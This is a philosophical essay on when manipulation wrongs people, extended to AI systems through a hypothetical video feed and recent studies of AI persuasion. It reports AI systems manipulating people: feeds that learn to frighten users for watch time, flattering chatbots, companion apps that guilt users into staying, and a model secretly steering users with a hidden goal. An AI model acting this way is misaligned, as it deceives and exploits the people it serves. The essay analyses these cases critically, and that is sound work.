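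The father's guilt trip is an even harder case for Gibert. The father hasn't invaded his daughter's privacy or threatened her, and he isn't misleading her, because she knows exactly what he is doing. Gibert could say that he does nothing wrong, but many people who have been guilt-tripped would disagree. Or she could say that the daughter has a right that he not use her guilt to decide how she spends her holiday. But that right seems to be just a right not to be manipulated.

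Renzo's *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), which the encyclopedia cites in connection with these difficulties, criticises Gibert's view. His own account of manipulation suggests one reason to reject hers. If a manipulator exploits his target's capacity to act for reasons and turns it against her, he seems to wrong her even if he does nothing else to her. Gibert could say that this infringes the target's right not to have that capacity exploited, but then the wrong would no longer come from some *other* right. A better reply would be to cite the basketball player, who also turns her opponent's judgment against him. Renzo too would then need to explain why this is acceptable in a game.

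Parmer adds that people complain about manipulation all the time, and that Gibert has to explain why so many of them are mistaken about what wronged them. This seems less of a problem than he suggests. People also complain that someone went behind their back. Whether that was wrong depends on whether they were entitled to know, but it would be pedantic to tell them they were mistaken. "He manipulated me" might similarly describe how someone infringed a right without naming the right.

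Gibert's view competes directly with the claim that treating someone as a tool is enough to wrong her, but it is easier to reconcile with a more modest claim about respect. Gibert says that rights against interference may or may not be based on our capacity for autonomous action, so someone could hold that we have these rights because we are owed respect as persons. A patient would then have a right to straightforward information because respecting him includes letting him decide what happens to his body.

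On this combined view, a manipulator would still wrong people by failing to respect them. But to judge whether he was being disrespectful, we would need to know what he owed the person he was talking to as well as how he chose his words. Defenders of the method reading can accept this and have some reason to, since the comparison of guilt trips with tact already suggested that we owe people reasons mainly when we try to influence decisions that are theirs to make.

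### Choices made by people who know less

Sunstein thinks that people who disagree about respect can still agree that manipulation is wrong. According to the abstract of his *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Kantians can rely on his earlier objection about autonomy and dignity. Welfarists, who think that what ultimately matters is how well people's lives go, have a different objection, which also applies to lies and paternalistic coercion. In all three cases, an outsider chooses in place of the person whose life it is, and the outsider probably knows less than she does about what would be good for her.

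A person usually knows more than a stranger about her tastes, her budget and what she would regret. An honest adviser can add what he knows and leave her to decide, while a manipulator steers her to the choice he prefers, which may ignore much of what she knows, and he may not care whether it is good for her. Sunstein had earlier connected this objection to John Stuart Mill's view that people know what is in their own best interests. He suggested that, for a welfarist, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It can be worth following even when manipulation looks beneficial, because people who think they know what is best for someone else are often wrong.

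The argument is most convincing when a company manipulates its customers. Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean deliberate efforts to discourage people from doing something by making it needlessly hard. For example, a gym might let people join online but make them cancel by letter. A member knows whether she still wants to go, and the gym has no reason to care as long as she pays.

Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to sludge, nudges, social pressure, deepfakes and artificial intelligence. He doubts that anyone can define the ordinary concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition will do if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. His proposal could still be sound even if Gibert is right, because a legislature may have good reason to create a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation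 whether or not people already have a moral one.

But regulators are outsiders too. The encyclopedia describes a dispute about *Phishing for Phools* (2015), in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call a number of sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire accused the two economists of assuming that any choice they found irrational must have been the result of manipulation, and of showing contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a welfarist who worries about how little manipulators know should have the same worry about regulators.

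The welfarist argument is weaker when the manipulator knows a great deal. The surgeon knows far more about the operation than her patient does, though he probably knows more about how he wants to live. But suppose she has been his friend for twenty years and knows that too. A welfarist can still say that she should follow the rule, because surgeons in general overestimate how well they understand their patients. But if she does understand him, following the rule in this case does nothing for his welfare, and a welfarist has no further objection on his behalf.

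Strict welfarists and people who believe in a duty of respect can therefore support the same law while disagreeing about why the surgeon's patient has a complaint, or whether he has one. Anyone who isn't a strict welfarist can accept both explanations. The patient can object that the surgeon might have been wrong about what was good for him, and also that the decision was his to make. If she was right, he can still make the second objection.

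## Whether an AI system can wrong the person it manipulates

Iago and the surgeon both want something from the person they influence, and can understand what they owe him. A program that picks videos for people to watch may not want or understand anything, yet people complain that such programs manipulate them. This complaint is puzzling on respect-based accounts, on which manipulation is wrong because of how one agent regards or uses another. The program may have no attitudes towards its users and no ends to use them for.

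### A feed that nobody meant to be frightening

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary case in which an engineer at Instagram builds a machine learning algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. The algorithm measures interest by how long people watch a video and how often they click on an advertisement, and it learns from data how to score well on these measures. After some training, it scores best by showing Americans far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive or frightening but can't look away. The engineer did not expect this, because he thought the algorithm would show people things they were already interested in.

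Suppose one of the frightened viewers, Nora, buys a gun. When people say an algorithm manipulated someone, they may just mean the people behind it did. But the engineer wasn't trying to frighten Nora or sell her a gun. If anything manipulated her, it seems to have been the algorithm.

The argument that starts from Mills's remark about levers partly fits this case. Most human manipulators have some standard besides what will work, if only because there are things they would be ashamed to say. The algorithm's only standard is what will work, so it operates Nora like an instrument more literally than Iago operates Othello. But the argument also depends on the manipulator having a duty to reason with people, and an algorithm that can't understand moral reasons has no duties. Nora may therefore be right that something handled her as a tool, but if she was wronged, someone other than the algorithm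 must have wronged her.

### Manipulation without an intention

Many definitions of manipulation would not count an algorithm as a manipulator. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss such definitions in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They quote Baron's view that manipulation has a *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind. The manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, and must show too little concern for her as an agent. A machine without intentions fails the first condition and perhaps the second. Pepp and colleagues point out that a rock shows no concern for anyone, but it can't show too little, because only something that ought to be concerned can do that. Other definitions are even harder for a machine to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of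 Philosophy, Radim Belohrad thinks that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones, which requires having real intentions.

On these views, nobody has manipulated Nora, because the algorithm isn't capable of manipulation and the engineer didn't try to manipulate her. Nobody has treated her as a tool either, so at most she can complain that someone was careless.

Defining manipulation only by the kind of influence it is, without reference to the influencer's mind, covers too much. Wood, for example, describes it as influence that circumvents or subverts a person's rational decision-making. In one of Pepp and colleagues' examples, Jane has had a superstitious fear of cracks in the pavement since childhood. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack and anxiously steps around it. In another, Daniel has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking.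 He sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and longs to get drunk. The mud and the stranger both influence someone in a way that bypasses reason, but it would be odd to say that either is manipulating anyone.

Pepp and colleagues deal with this by adding that a thing's behaviour or feature manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that sort of influence on her or on people like her. The algorithm meets this condition because it shows Nora those videos on account of their tendency to keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to, whereas the stranger's effect on Daniel doesn't explain why he looks the way he does. The condition also fits Wood's suggestion that advertising as an institution manipulates people, whatever individual advertisers intend. Jingles may be so common partly because they get people to buy things on a passing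 whim, though Pepp and colleagues admit that this explanation is too simple.

This seems a good account of what the algorithm and human manipulators have in common, but it doesn't show that Nora has a complaint against the algorithm. A dog that whines at dinner because whining gets it scraps probably meets the condition too. Owners say that their dogs manipulate them, but they don't think the dogs have failed to respect them. If manipulation needs no intention, some manipulators can't wrong anyone, and identifying the manipulator no longer tells us who is to blame.

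Pepp and colleagues want such a concept for a practical reason. Following Sally Haslanger, they suggest asking what we need a concept of manipulation for. One purpose is to identify the things that manipulate people systematically so that we can regulate them. It would be hopeless to regulate every streak of mud, and risky to let courts guess at people's inner motives, but a law can regulate an algorithm based on what it does and why it keeps doing it. That is a good reason for a legislature to use the concept, but a concept designed for regulators may not also explain the moral complaint of someone like Nora.

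### Looser senses of the word

Pepp and colleagues also consider the possibility that machines don't strictly manipulate anyone, but that it helps to talk as if they did. Detectives say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without thinking that the scene has told them anything. Similarly, we might call an algorithm manipulative to predict what it will do, or to bring it to the attention of people who can be blamed for it. On this approach, saying that the algorithm used Nora as a tool is a figure of speech, though it may be a useful one if it leads us to ask who set the algorithm up and what they hoped to gain.

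In another chapter of the same book, Sven Nyholm takes a middle position. Like Baron, he thinks of manipulativeness as a vice, and he doubts that any current technology is a sophisticated enough moral agent to have vices. But he thinks machines can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way. Just as a robot can smile without the feeling that goes with a smile, it can deceive people, pressure them or play on their needs without the agency that makes this a vice. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey go further and hold that if people end up with false ideas after dealing with a machine, it has deceived them, whether or not it could intend to.

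Nyholm also thinks that machines can belong to teams that manipulate people. A military robot may operate by itself for a while, but people designed it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it. He says much the same about the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon, which we can see as part of the companies' own activity. Nora can therefore complain about the company, because her two hours of horrified watching serve its ends, such as selling advertisements. So the purpose reading of the tool charge, on which the target objects to serving someone else's ends, still applies even though the algorithm has no ends.

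However, the people on a team may not know what their machine is doing. When a salesman bullies customers without his boss's knowledge, we blame the salesman first, and the boss only if she should have supervised him better. In Nora's case there is no salesman to blame, so whether the team has wronged her must depend entirely on what its members knew and what they should have found out.

On Klenk's view, a manipulator need only be indifferent to whether his influence reveals reasons. This might seem to avoid the problem, since an algorithm is indifferent to everything. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), Klenk says one advantage of his view is that it covers "unwitting" manipulation by generative AI. But he also sees a risk that these systems will turn out to be *necessarily* manipulative. If a program that can't care about reasons is always indifferent to them, then a chatbot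 manipulates a man even when it correctly explains his tax return.

One solution is to ask what the program's output depends on instead of what the program cares about. Suppose developers trained the chatbot to give explanations that help people catch their own mistakes. It still cares about nothing, but if its explanations had been worse at showing people what they had reason to do, it would have given different ones. That isn't true of Nora's algorithm. This version of the view distinguishes the two programs, but indifference in this sense is a fact about how a program works, and a program doesn't insult anyone by working in a certain way. Nora can feel insulted only by the people who chose to make her algorithm work that way or who allowed it to.

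### People who took too little care

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* names the algorithm as the manipulator but puts the duty on companies, which should take precautions before they release such algorithms. This is sensible, but it makes Nora's complaint sound like one about negligence. A company can carelessly endanger its customers, for example by selling them badly made ladders, without treating them as tools.

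Nora may have a further complaint. By making watching time the only measure of success, the company decided that what she saw would depend only on how she reacted, even though it didn't choose the frightening videos itself. The engineer can reply that he took watching as a sign that people had found something worth watching. A librarian makes the same assumption when she orders more copies of the books that people borrow, and nobody thinks she is manipulating her readers. If the engineer's mistake was reasonable, he hasn't disrespected Nora, and perhaps nobody has wronged her yet.

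Suppose, however, that in March someone at the company notices that frightened people watch the longest, and her managers leave the algorithm alone because advertising revenue is up. The algorithm hasn't changed, but people now keep it running because of what it does to viewers like Nora. They are using her fear to keep her watching so that they can make money. Both the method and purpose readings of the tool charge apply to them, even though none of them chose any of the videos.

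The engineer's excuse also gets weaker as people learn more about such systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which systems might learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. A language model learns by imitating human writing, some of which is manipulative. And a system rewarded for clicks, watching time or approval may learn to manipulate people because that earns more reward. For example, it might steer people into a long series of videos that they keep watching only because they have already spent so much time on it. Someone who has read this and still rewards a system for watching time alone can't claim to be surprised by what happened to Nora.

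### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues emphasise that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe. They divide what designers should look for into incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking for a path from the system's choices to its reward that passes through the user. In Nora's case, the path goes from the video to her fear to the minutes she spends watching. Incentives tend to be more worrying when the system is optimising its reward over weeks, because addiction takes time to develop. But a system can have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because it has too little data to learn that frightening people works.

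Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider *intent*, which a system has, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They state that this is not a claim about machine minds or moral status. One test is whether the system would change its behaviour if the effects were different. If calm people started watching for longer than frightened ones and the system switched to soothing videos, that would be some evidence that it had picked frightening videos for their effect.

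*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking them, since they may not know, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. *Harm* is also hard to measure, because we need something to compare the outcome with. We can't just compare the person with how she was at the start, because people change anyway, often for the better. A news site that informs its readers has changed them without harming them. Some researchers instead try to estimate how people would have changed without the system.

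These distinctions help us find out what a system does, but a system could have all four features and still be unable to wrong anyone. Planning alone isn't enough, since a chess program plans several moves ahead without respecting or disrespecting its opponent. If an AI system could understand moral reasons and act on them, it would owe people respect as anyone else does, and Nora could complain about the system itself.

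None of the four quite matches what the method reading objects to, either, since the father's guilt trip isn't covert and the surgeon's patient comes to no harm. Carroll and colleagues come closest in their discussion of harm, where they describe a proposal by Zachary Kenton and others that treats bypassing a person's rational deliberation as a harm in itself.

### Tarsney's standard

People who audit AI systems have to do their work before philosophers decide whether machines have intentions. *ASSERT* (2026) describes an audit method that classifies a chatbot's statements as deceptive if they are unreliable when checked against the facts supplied to the auditor. The method doesn't consider intent, because a transcript doesn't reveal it. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system can deceive only if it can produce false beliefs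 in others to achieve its own goals. These views needn't conflict, since someone could think that only some systems can deceive and still want auditors to flag misleading statements from all of them.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney sets out the most detailed standard of this kind for manipulation, and argues that we should hold AI systems to a stricter standard than people. We tolerate a good deal of mild deception from each other. For example, a lawyer tells the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, and a car company advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. We accept this because we expect it, we understand other people well enough to allow for it, and nobody is so much cleverer than the rest of us that they can do much damage without outright lies.

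Tarsney thinks none of this holds for AI. A language model can write personalised messages to millions of people at once. Future systems may be able to persuade people very effectively without saying anything we would call dishonest in a person. People may also come to trust these systems blindly. Tarsney relies on his navigation app so completely that it could easily send him past particular restaurants. He also cites three reasons from Owain Evans and colleagues for thinking stricter rules would be workable: AI systems might be able to meet higher standards than people can, protecting their right to lie seems less important, and it could take much less effort to check whether they comply.

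Tarsney thinks a standard for AI should meet three requirements. It should cover more than falsehoods, since a politician can mislead voters by saying that "some people" may pay more tax when he knows that everyone will. It shouldn't depend on what happens inside the system, because that is hard to establish and makes little difference to the danger. And it should judge the effect on a person by what she would think on reflection, not by what is true or good for her. Otherwise the standard would allow a system to hide side effects to convince people, correctly, that a vaccine is safe, or to exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get them to be more active. Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general, but he doesn't want machines to treat people paternalistically, because this would in effect promote the values of whoever builds or regulates the machines.

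He therefore proposes to compare what a person believes or chooses with what she would endorse in *semi-ideal conditions*. She is in these conditions if someone has shown her all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and she has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. We could put real people in something close to these conditions and ask them. Philosophers often imagine perfectly rational people with unlimited time instead, but nobody can find out what such people would decide.

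A statement is *deceptive* on a given question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a diet works, but would put it at 60 percent if she had seen all the evidence and had time to consider it. A statement that lowers her estimate to 20 percent is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 95 percent, because it leaves her 35 points off instead of 30.

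A statement is *manipulative* if it tends to make a person choose something that she would consider, from the semi-ideal point of view, worse than what she would otherwise have chosen. To "endorse" a belief or choice from that point of view is to think it appropriate to her *actual* situation. This matters because someone with all the information would see no point in looking for more, but she might still advise her less informed self to look before deciding.

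Tarsney writes about language models, but we can apply the same test to Nora's feed. If she would reject the gun after seeing what is known about the risk of insurrection and of keeping a gun at home, the feed manipulated her. We don't need to know whether the algorithm or the engineer intended anything. Tarsney objects to an earlier definition by Carroll and colleagues, under which a system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. He thinks the "as if" brings back most of the difficulties in attributing intentions. He also doesn't require manipulation to be covert.

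In principle, one could test a system by comparing people's choices before they use it, after they use it, and in semi-ideal conditions. But Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours for each model, and there are far too many models. He suggests building AI systems that check other systems' output and add missing information. He also wants whoever publishes AI-generated text to disclose which model wrote it, the prompt that produced it and the full, unedited output. He calls this approach "minimal paternalism", because it answers misleading speech with more speech and leaves people to make up their own minds.

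Tarsney's test is much less demanding about how a system influences people. The surgeon's patient would presumably agree to the operation if he knew all the facts and had time to think, so an AI system that got him to agree by quoting only the survival rate would pass. Suppose a system frightened a woman into staying away from an abusive partner by falsely telling her that everyone would despise her if she went back. It would fail the test for deception, because it deceived her about what people think of her, but it would pass the test for manipulation, because she would endorse staying away. If it frightened her with something true, it might pass both tests.

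Tarsney accepts this kind of result. He criticises Kenton and colleagues for looking at whether a machine bypasses someone's deliberation, because a machine might use her intuitions and mental shortcuts to lead her to wise choices. He thinks the test should be whether she ends up with beliefs and choices that she would endorse on informed reflection. That may be reasonable for a regulator to measure, and it would catch most of what Iago does to Othello. But someone who thinks people are owed reasons will object that a system can pass Tarsney's test every time and still treat people as tools, even if it treats them well.

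### When there is no settled answer

Tarsney's test also works only if there is something definite that a person would choose on reflection. Often there is, but suppose a student asks an AI system whether she should become a doctor or a musician. With all the information and a year to think, she might choose either, depending on whose memoirs she read first. She couldn't read everything at once, so whoever put her in semi-ideal conditions would have to decide what came first, just as the surgeon has to put one of her two figures first. If the student could endorse either career, the test can't determine whether a system that steers her towards medicine is advising or manipulating her.

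*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this as a general problem for anyone who wants AI to help people achieve their goals. People's goals are partly unsettled, and other people can change them. We want AI to be able to change them through good counsel but not manipulation, and the author thinks nobody has found a principled way to separate the two. We tend to call an influence counsel if we like it and manipulation if we don't.

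The post considers several ways of drawing the line. One is to compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, and to penalise any difference. But telling someone a plain fact can change what she wants, so this would penalise honest information too. Another, close to Tarsney's, counts influence as counsel if it moves a person towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and in good circumstances, and as manipulation if it moves her away from them. The author thinks this idea is worth considering but doesn't know how one could train a system to want it. The author also worries about a powerful system that respects people's values at every step while gradually changing those values. Asking people what they would endorse would then offer little protection, because the system would already have changed their answers.

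A third suggestion is that an AI should give people relevant information but have no preference about what they end up wanting. Such an AI would resemble the teacher who shows a student what he loves about history and accepts it if she isn't interested. The post's author rejects this suggestion because a system can't explain anything new and difficult unless it tries to make sure people understand, and what they understand affects what they want. This objection seems too quick. A doctor can work hard to make a patient understand his illness, knowing that he will probably then refuse treatment, without shaping her explanation to make him refuse. She cares whether he understands but leaves the choice to him.

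The author has a deeper reason for doubt, however. People's choices have causes, but we think of counsel as leaving a decision to someone's free will, which we imagine as uncaused. The better a system can predict people's choices, the harder it is to say that it leaves those choices to them. If a system could correctly predict which career the student would choose after each explanation it could give her, then any explanation it gave would send her into a career it had predicted.

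An old friend may be in nearly the same position, though, and we still think he can give her advice. If he told her about the long hours that doctors work because she would want to take them into account, he was advising her, even if he knew what she would decide, but if he told her because he wanted her in his band, he was manipulating her. When a system has no reasons of its own, we have to ask what its developers trained it to achieve. They might have rewarded it when people could afterwards explain the case for each option, or when people chose medicine. A medical school that paid for training that rewarded the choice of medicine would be using her, whichever career she would have chosen on reflection.

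## Which kinds of AI persuasion treat people as tools

We can most easily know what a system's makers wanted it to achieve when they are researchers who publish the instructions they gave it. In several recent experiments, researchers told AI systems to change people's minds or keep them talking, and measured how well this worked.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid online participants to discuss a British policy in a text chat. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about the policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a human persuader or an AI system, without knowing which it was. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

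The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the statement, compared with the control group |
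|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

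The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

We can't conclude from these numbers that anyone was manipulated. A persuader who wins because she has better arguments doesn't treat her listener as a tool, so we need to know how the AI systems won. They seem to have won mainly by producing more text. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the systems did no better than the coached debaters.

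An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

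Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better, but they can't tell from their data which is right. Each claim may add a little persuasive force, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The difference matters morally because a listener who finds the one argument that bears on her situation is responding to a reason, while a listener who is impressed only by the number of arguments would be persuaded almost regardless of their content.

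### Persuasion and accuracy

The AI systems relied on facts because the researchers told them to, based on an earlier experiment that found facts persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment, in which 76,977 British adults talked to AI systems about one or more of 707 political issues. The systems followed one of eight strategies. Those told to give facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Systems that began by drawing out the listener's own views, as the canvassers in Marshall's example do, did worse than those given no strategy.

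The instruction to give facts also made some systems less truthful, so this result is less encouraging than it sounds for anyone who thinks we owe each other reasons. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others. Across the whole study, 19 percent of claims were inaccurate, but the figure was nearly 30 percent in the conversations that the researchers predicted would be the most persuasive.

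The systems do not seem to have persuaded people through their false claims. When the researchers told one system to make things up, it said more false things but didn't become significantly more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy may be a by-product of trying to persuade. If so, these systems are more like bullshitters, to whom Klenk compares manipulators, than like liars.

The researchers also built a system that comes close to choosing words purely for their effect on the listener. They trained a second AI model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading system wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model selected one solely because it had the highest predicted effect. In smaller, openly available systems, this added 2.3 points to the average shift and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage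 points. In the leading commercial systems, it added only about 0.6 points.

### A system that uses only true arguments

An obvious improvement would be to limit such a system to true statements. Suppose a city is about to vote on whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. The campaign in favour hires a company whose system has a list of forty true and relevant arguments about the charge. The system predicts how much each argument would raise a voter's rating of the charge, then sends her the one with the largest predicted increase.

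Ruth starts at 40 out of 100. She has mentioned that her son has asthma, so the system predicts that evidence about exhaust fumes and children's lungs will move her up by 9 points. It predicts that the plan to spend the money on buses will move her up by 4. The list also includes a true argument that the charge will be hard on people who work night shifts, as Ruth's sister does. The system predicts that this would move Ruth down by 6 points, so it will never tell her about it.

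Ruth hears about the exhaust fumes and decides to vote for the charge. She now has a good reason she didn't have before, and she would have no complaint if a friend had told her the same thing because he thought she would want to know. On the method reading of the tool charge, which objects to how someone influences us, she does have a complaint against the people who set up the system, because it sent her this argument for its 9 points and would have sent the one about buses if that had scored higher.

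However, the score depends on Ruth's own judgment. If she were a perfect reasoner, every argument would move her exactly as far as it should. The argument in favour that moved her most would then be the strongest one for her, and the system would have picked a different one if her son didn't have asthma. Choosing words for their effect on such a person would be a reliable way of finding good reasons to give her. In Gorin's terms, the influence would track reasons, because the system would be selecting arguments by her responses, and those would depend on how good the arguments were.

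Real people aren't like this, as the experiments with inaccurate claims show. Suppose the system predicts that Ruth will move up by 11 points if she hears, truthfully, that most people on her street support the charge. Her neighbours' opinion may be weak evidence that the charge is a good idea, but it would move her that far because she hates being the odd one out. The system will tell her about her neighbours and won't mention her son's lungs. The method reading is most convincing here, because the system had a good reason to offer and used something more effective instead.

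Even a perfect reasoner could complain about the argument about night shifts. If she takes the system for a neutral adviser, she will assume it has given her the most important information available to it, and she will end up favouring the charge more than the full evidence warrants. So when each argument is good, her complaint is mostly about what the system leaves out.

The purpose reading gives a simpler answer. It objects to persuasion that serves someone else's ends, and the campaign has paid for the system to win Ruth's vote. If Ruth had bought the same system to talk herself into cycling to work, it would choose arguments in the same way, but for her own end. However, a volunteer who knocks on her door also wants her vote, so the purpose reading doesn't explain what is special about the system.

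On the goal-control reading, the question is whether the campaign has settled what Ruth will aim at. It has settled what it wants her to do, and the system can keep going through its list of arguments until she agrees. But she can reject each argument if it is a bad one, as a smoker can reject a persistent friend's evidence. The system chooses which arguments it gives her to judge. This gives it a lot of power if it is her only source on the charge, but much less if the other side has leafleted her street.

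Renzo thinks manipulators intend to make people respond badly to the reasons they have. He would probably not object to the argument about exhaust fumes, which leads Ruth to support the charge for a good reason. The message about her neighbours is closer to what he has in mind, but possibly nobody at the campaign planned it or even knows about it. The staff have only arranged for her to hear whatever persuades her, and if they sincerely think she ought to support the charge, it is hard to say that they intend her to reason badly.

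Noggle would judge the messages by the mistakes they lead Ruth to make. She makes no mistake about the exhaust fumes, but she does make one if she gives her neighbours' views too much weight, or if she thinks the case is stronger than it is because she has heard only one side. His account gives no particular reason to object to the rule that selects the messages.

For Gibert, manipulation is wrong only if it infringes some other right, and giving someone more reasons doesn't count as manipulation. So if the company had learned about the asthma from stolen medical records, she could say that it had violated the family's privacy, but not that it had manipulated Ruth by telling her about exhaust fumes. Personal details seem to help persuaders very little, though. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the system details about the listener made it less than half a point more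 persuasive on average. Gibert's view therefore gives little ground for objecting to most of what made those systems persuasive.

### Hidden goals and manipulative techniques

Google DeepMind researchers have tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly tried to steer them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

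In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3 percent of the system's responses when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it didn't. Both versions changed more minds on policy than the cards did, but the version with those instructions wasn't significantly more effective than the other. On health, it persuaded more people to switch supplements than either the other version or the cards. Results varied by country, and participants in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States.

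Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. They measure process harm by counting manipulative techniques, and use changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They think the process is harmful even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the target's ability to deliberate. This is close to the respect-based view, on which Ruth could object to an attempt to manipulate her even if it had no effect.

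An auditor who only counted manipulative techniques, however, would find nothing wrong with the system that talks to Ruth. It doesn't threaten her, shame her or promise her anything false, and even the message about her neighbours is factual. To tell whether the system treats her as a tool, the auditor would have to look at how it selects its messages. The second version of Gemini raises the same difficulty, since the researchers told it to be honest but also to pursue a goal that it kept from the people it was advising.

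### Flattery

People who ask for advice often want to hear that they did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had voted that the poster was at fault. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

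Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some used a version that flattered them by endorsing what they had done, and others used one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who used the flattering version were about one point surer that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. The flattering version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict.

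The chatbot resembles Carlos, who praises his boss's work and would have praised it even if it had been bad. A user who asked for an outside opinion and was in the right might hear exactly what an honest friend would say, but she couldn't learn anything from it, because the chatbot would have said much the same if she had been in the wrong. Noggle can say that the flattery leads people into mistakes about themselves, provided the forum's verdicts are roughly right. Renzo has more trouble with this case, because the developers may not have wanted anyone to misjudge a quarrel.

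Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it keeps people coming back. As with Nora's feed, a company that knowingly keeps the flattery for repeat business is doing something worse than being careless.

### Guilt at parting

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations with six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by implying that leaving would hurt the companion or by hinting at a secret. The sixth app, which a public benefit corporation designed to support people's well-being, produced no such replies.

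De Freitas and colleagues then tested such messages on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average when Jessie wished them a peaceful day, 42 seconds when she said that she existed solely for them and begged them not to leave, and 98 seconds when she said there was one more thing she wanted to tell them. In the last case, they sent 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.2 in the control group.

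The guilt-inducing message is wrong on all three readings of the tool charge if the company uses it to keep people on the app, where their time helps the company sell advertisements or subscriptions. The goal-control reading fits better here than in Ruth's case. Ruth hadn't made up her mind, whereas the user has decided to leave and said so, and the message is meant to reverse that decision.

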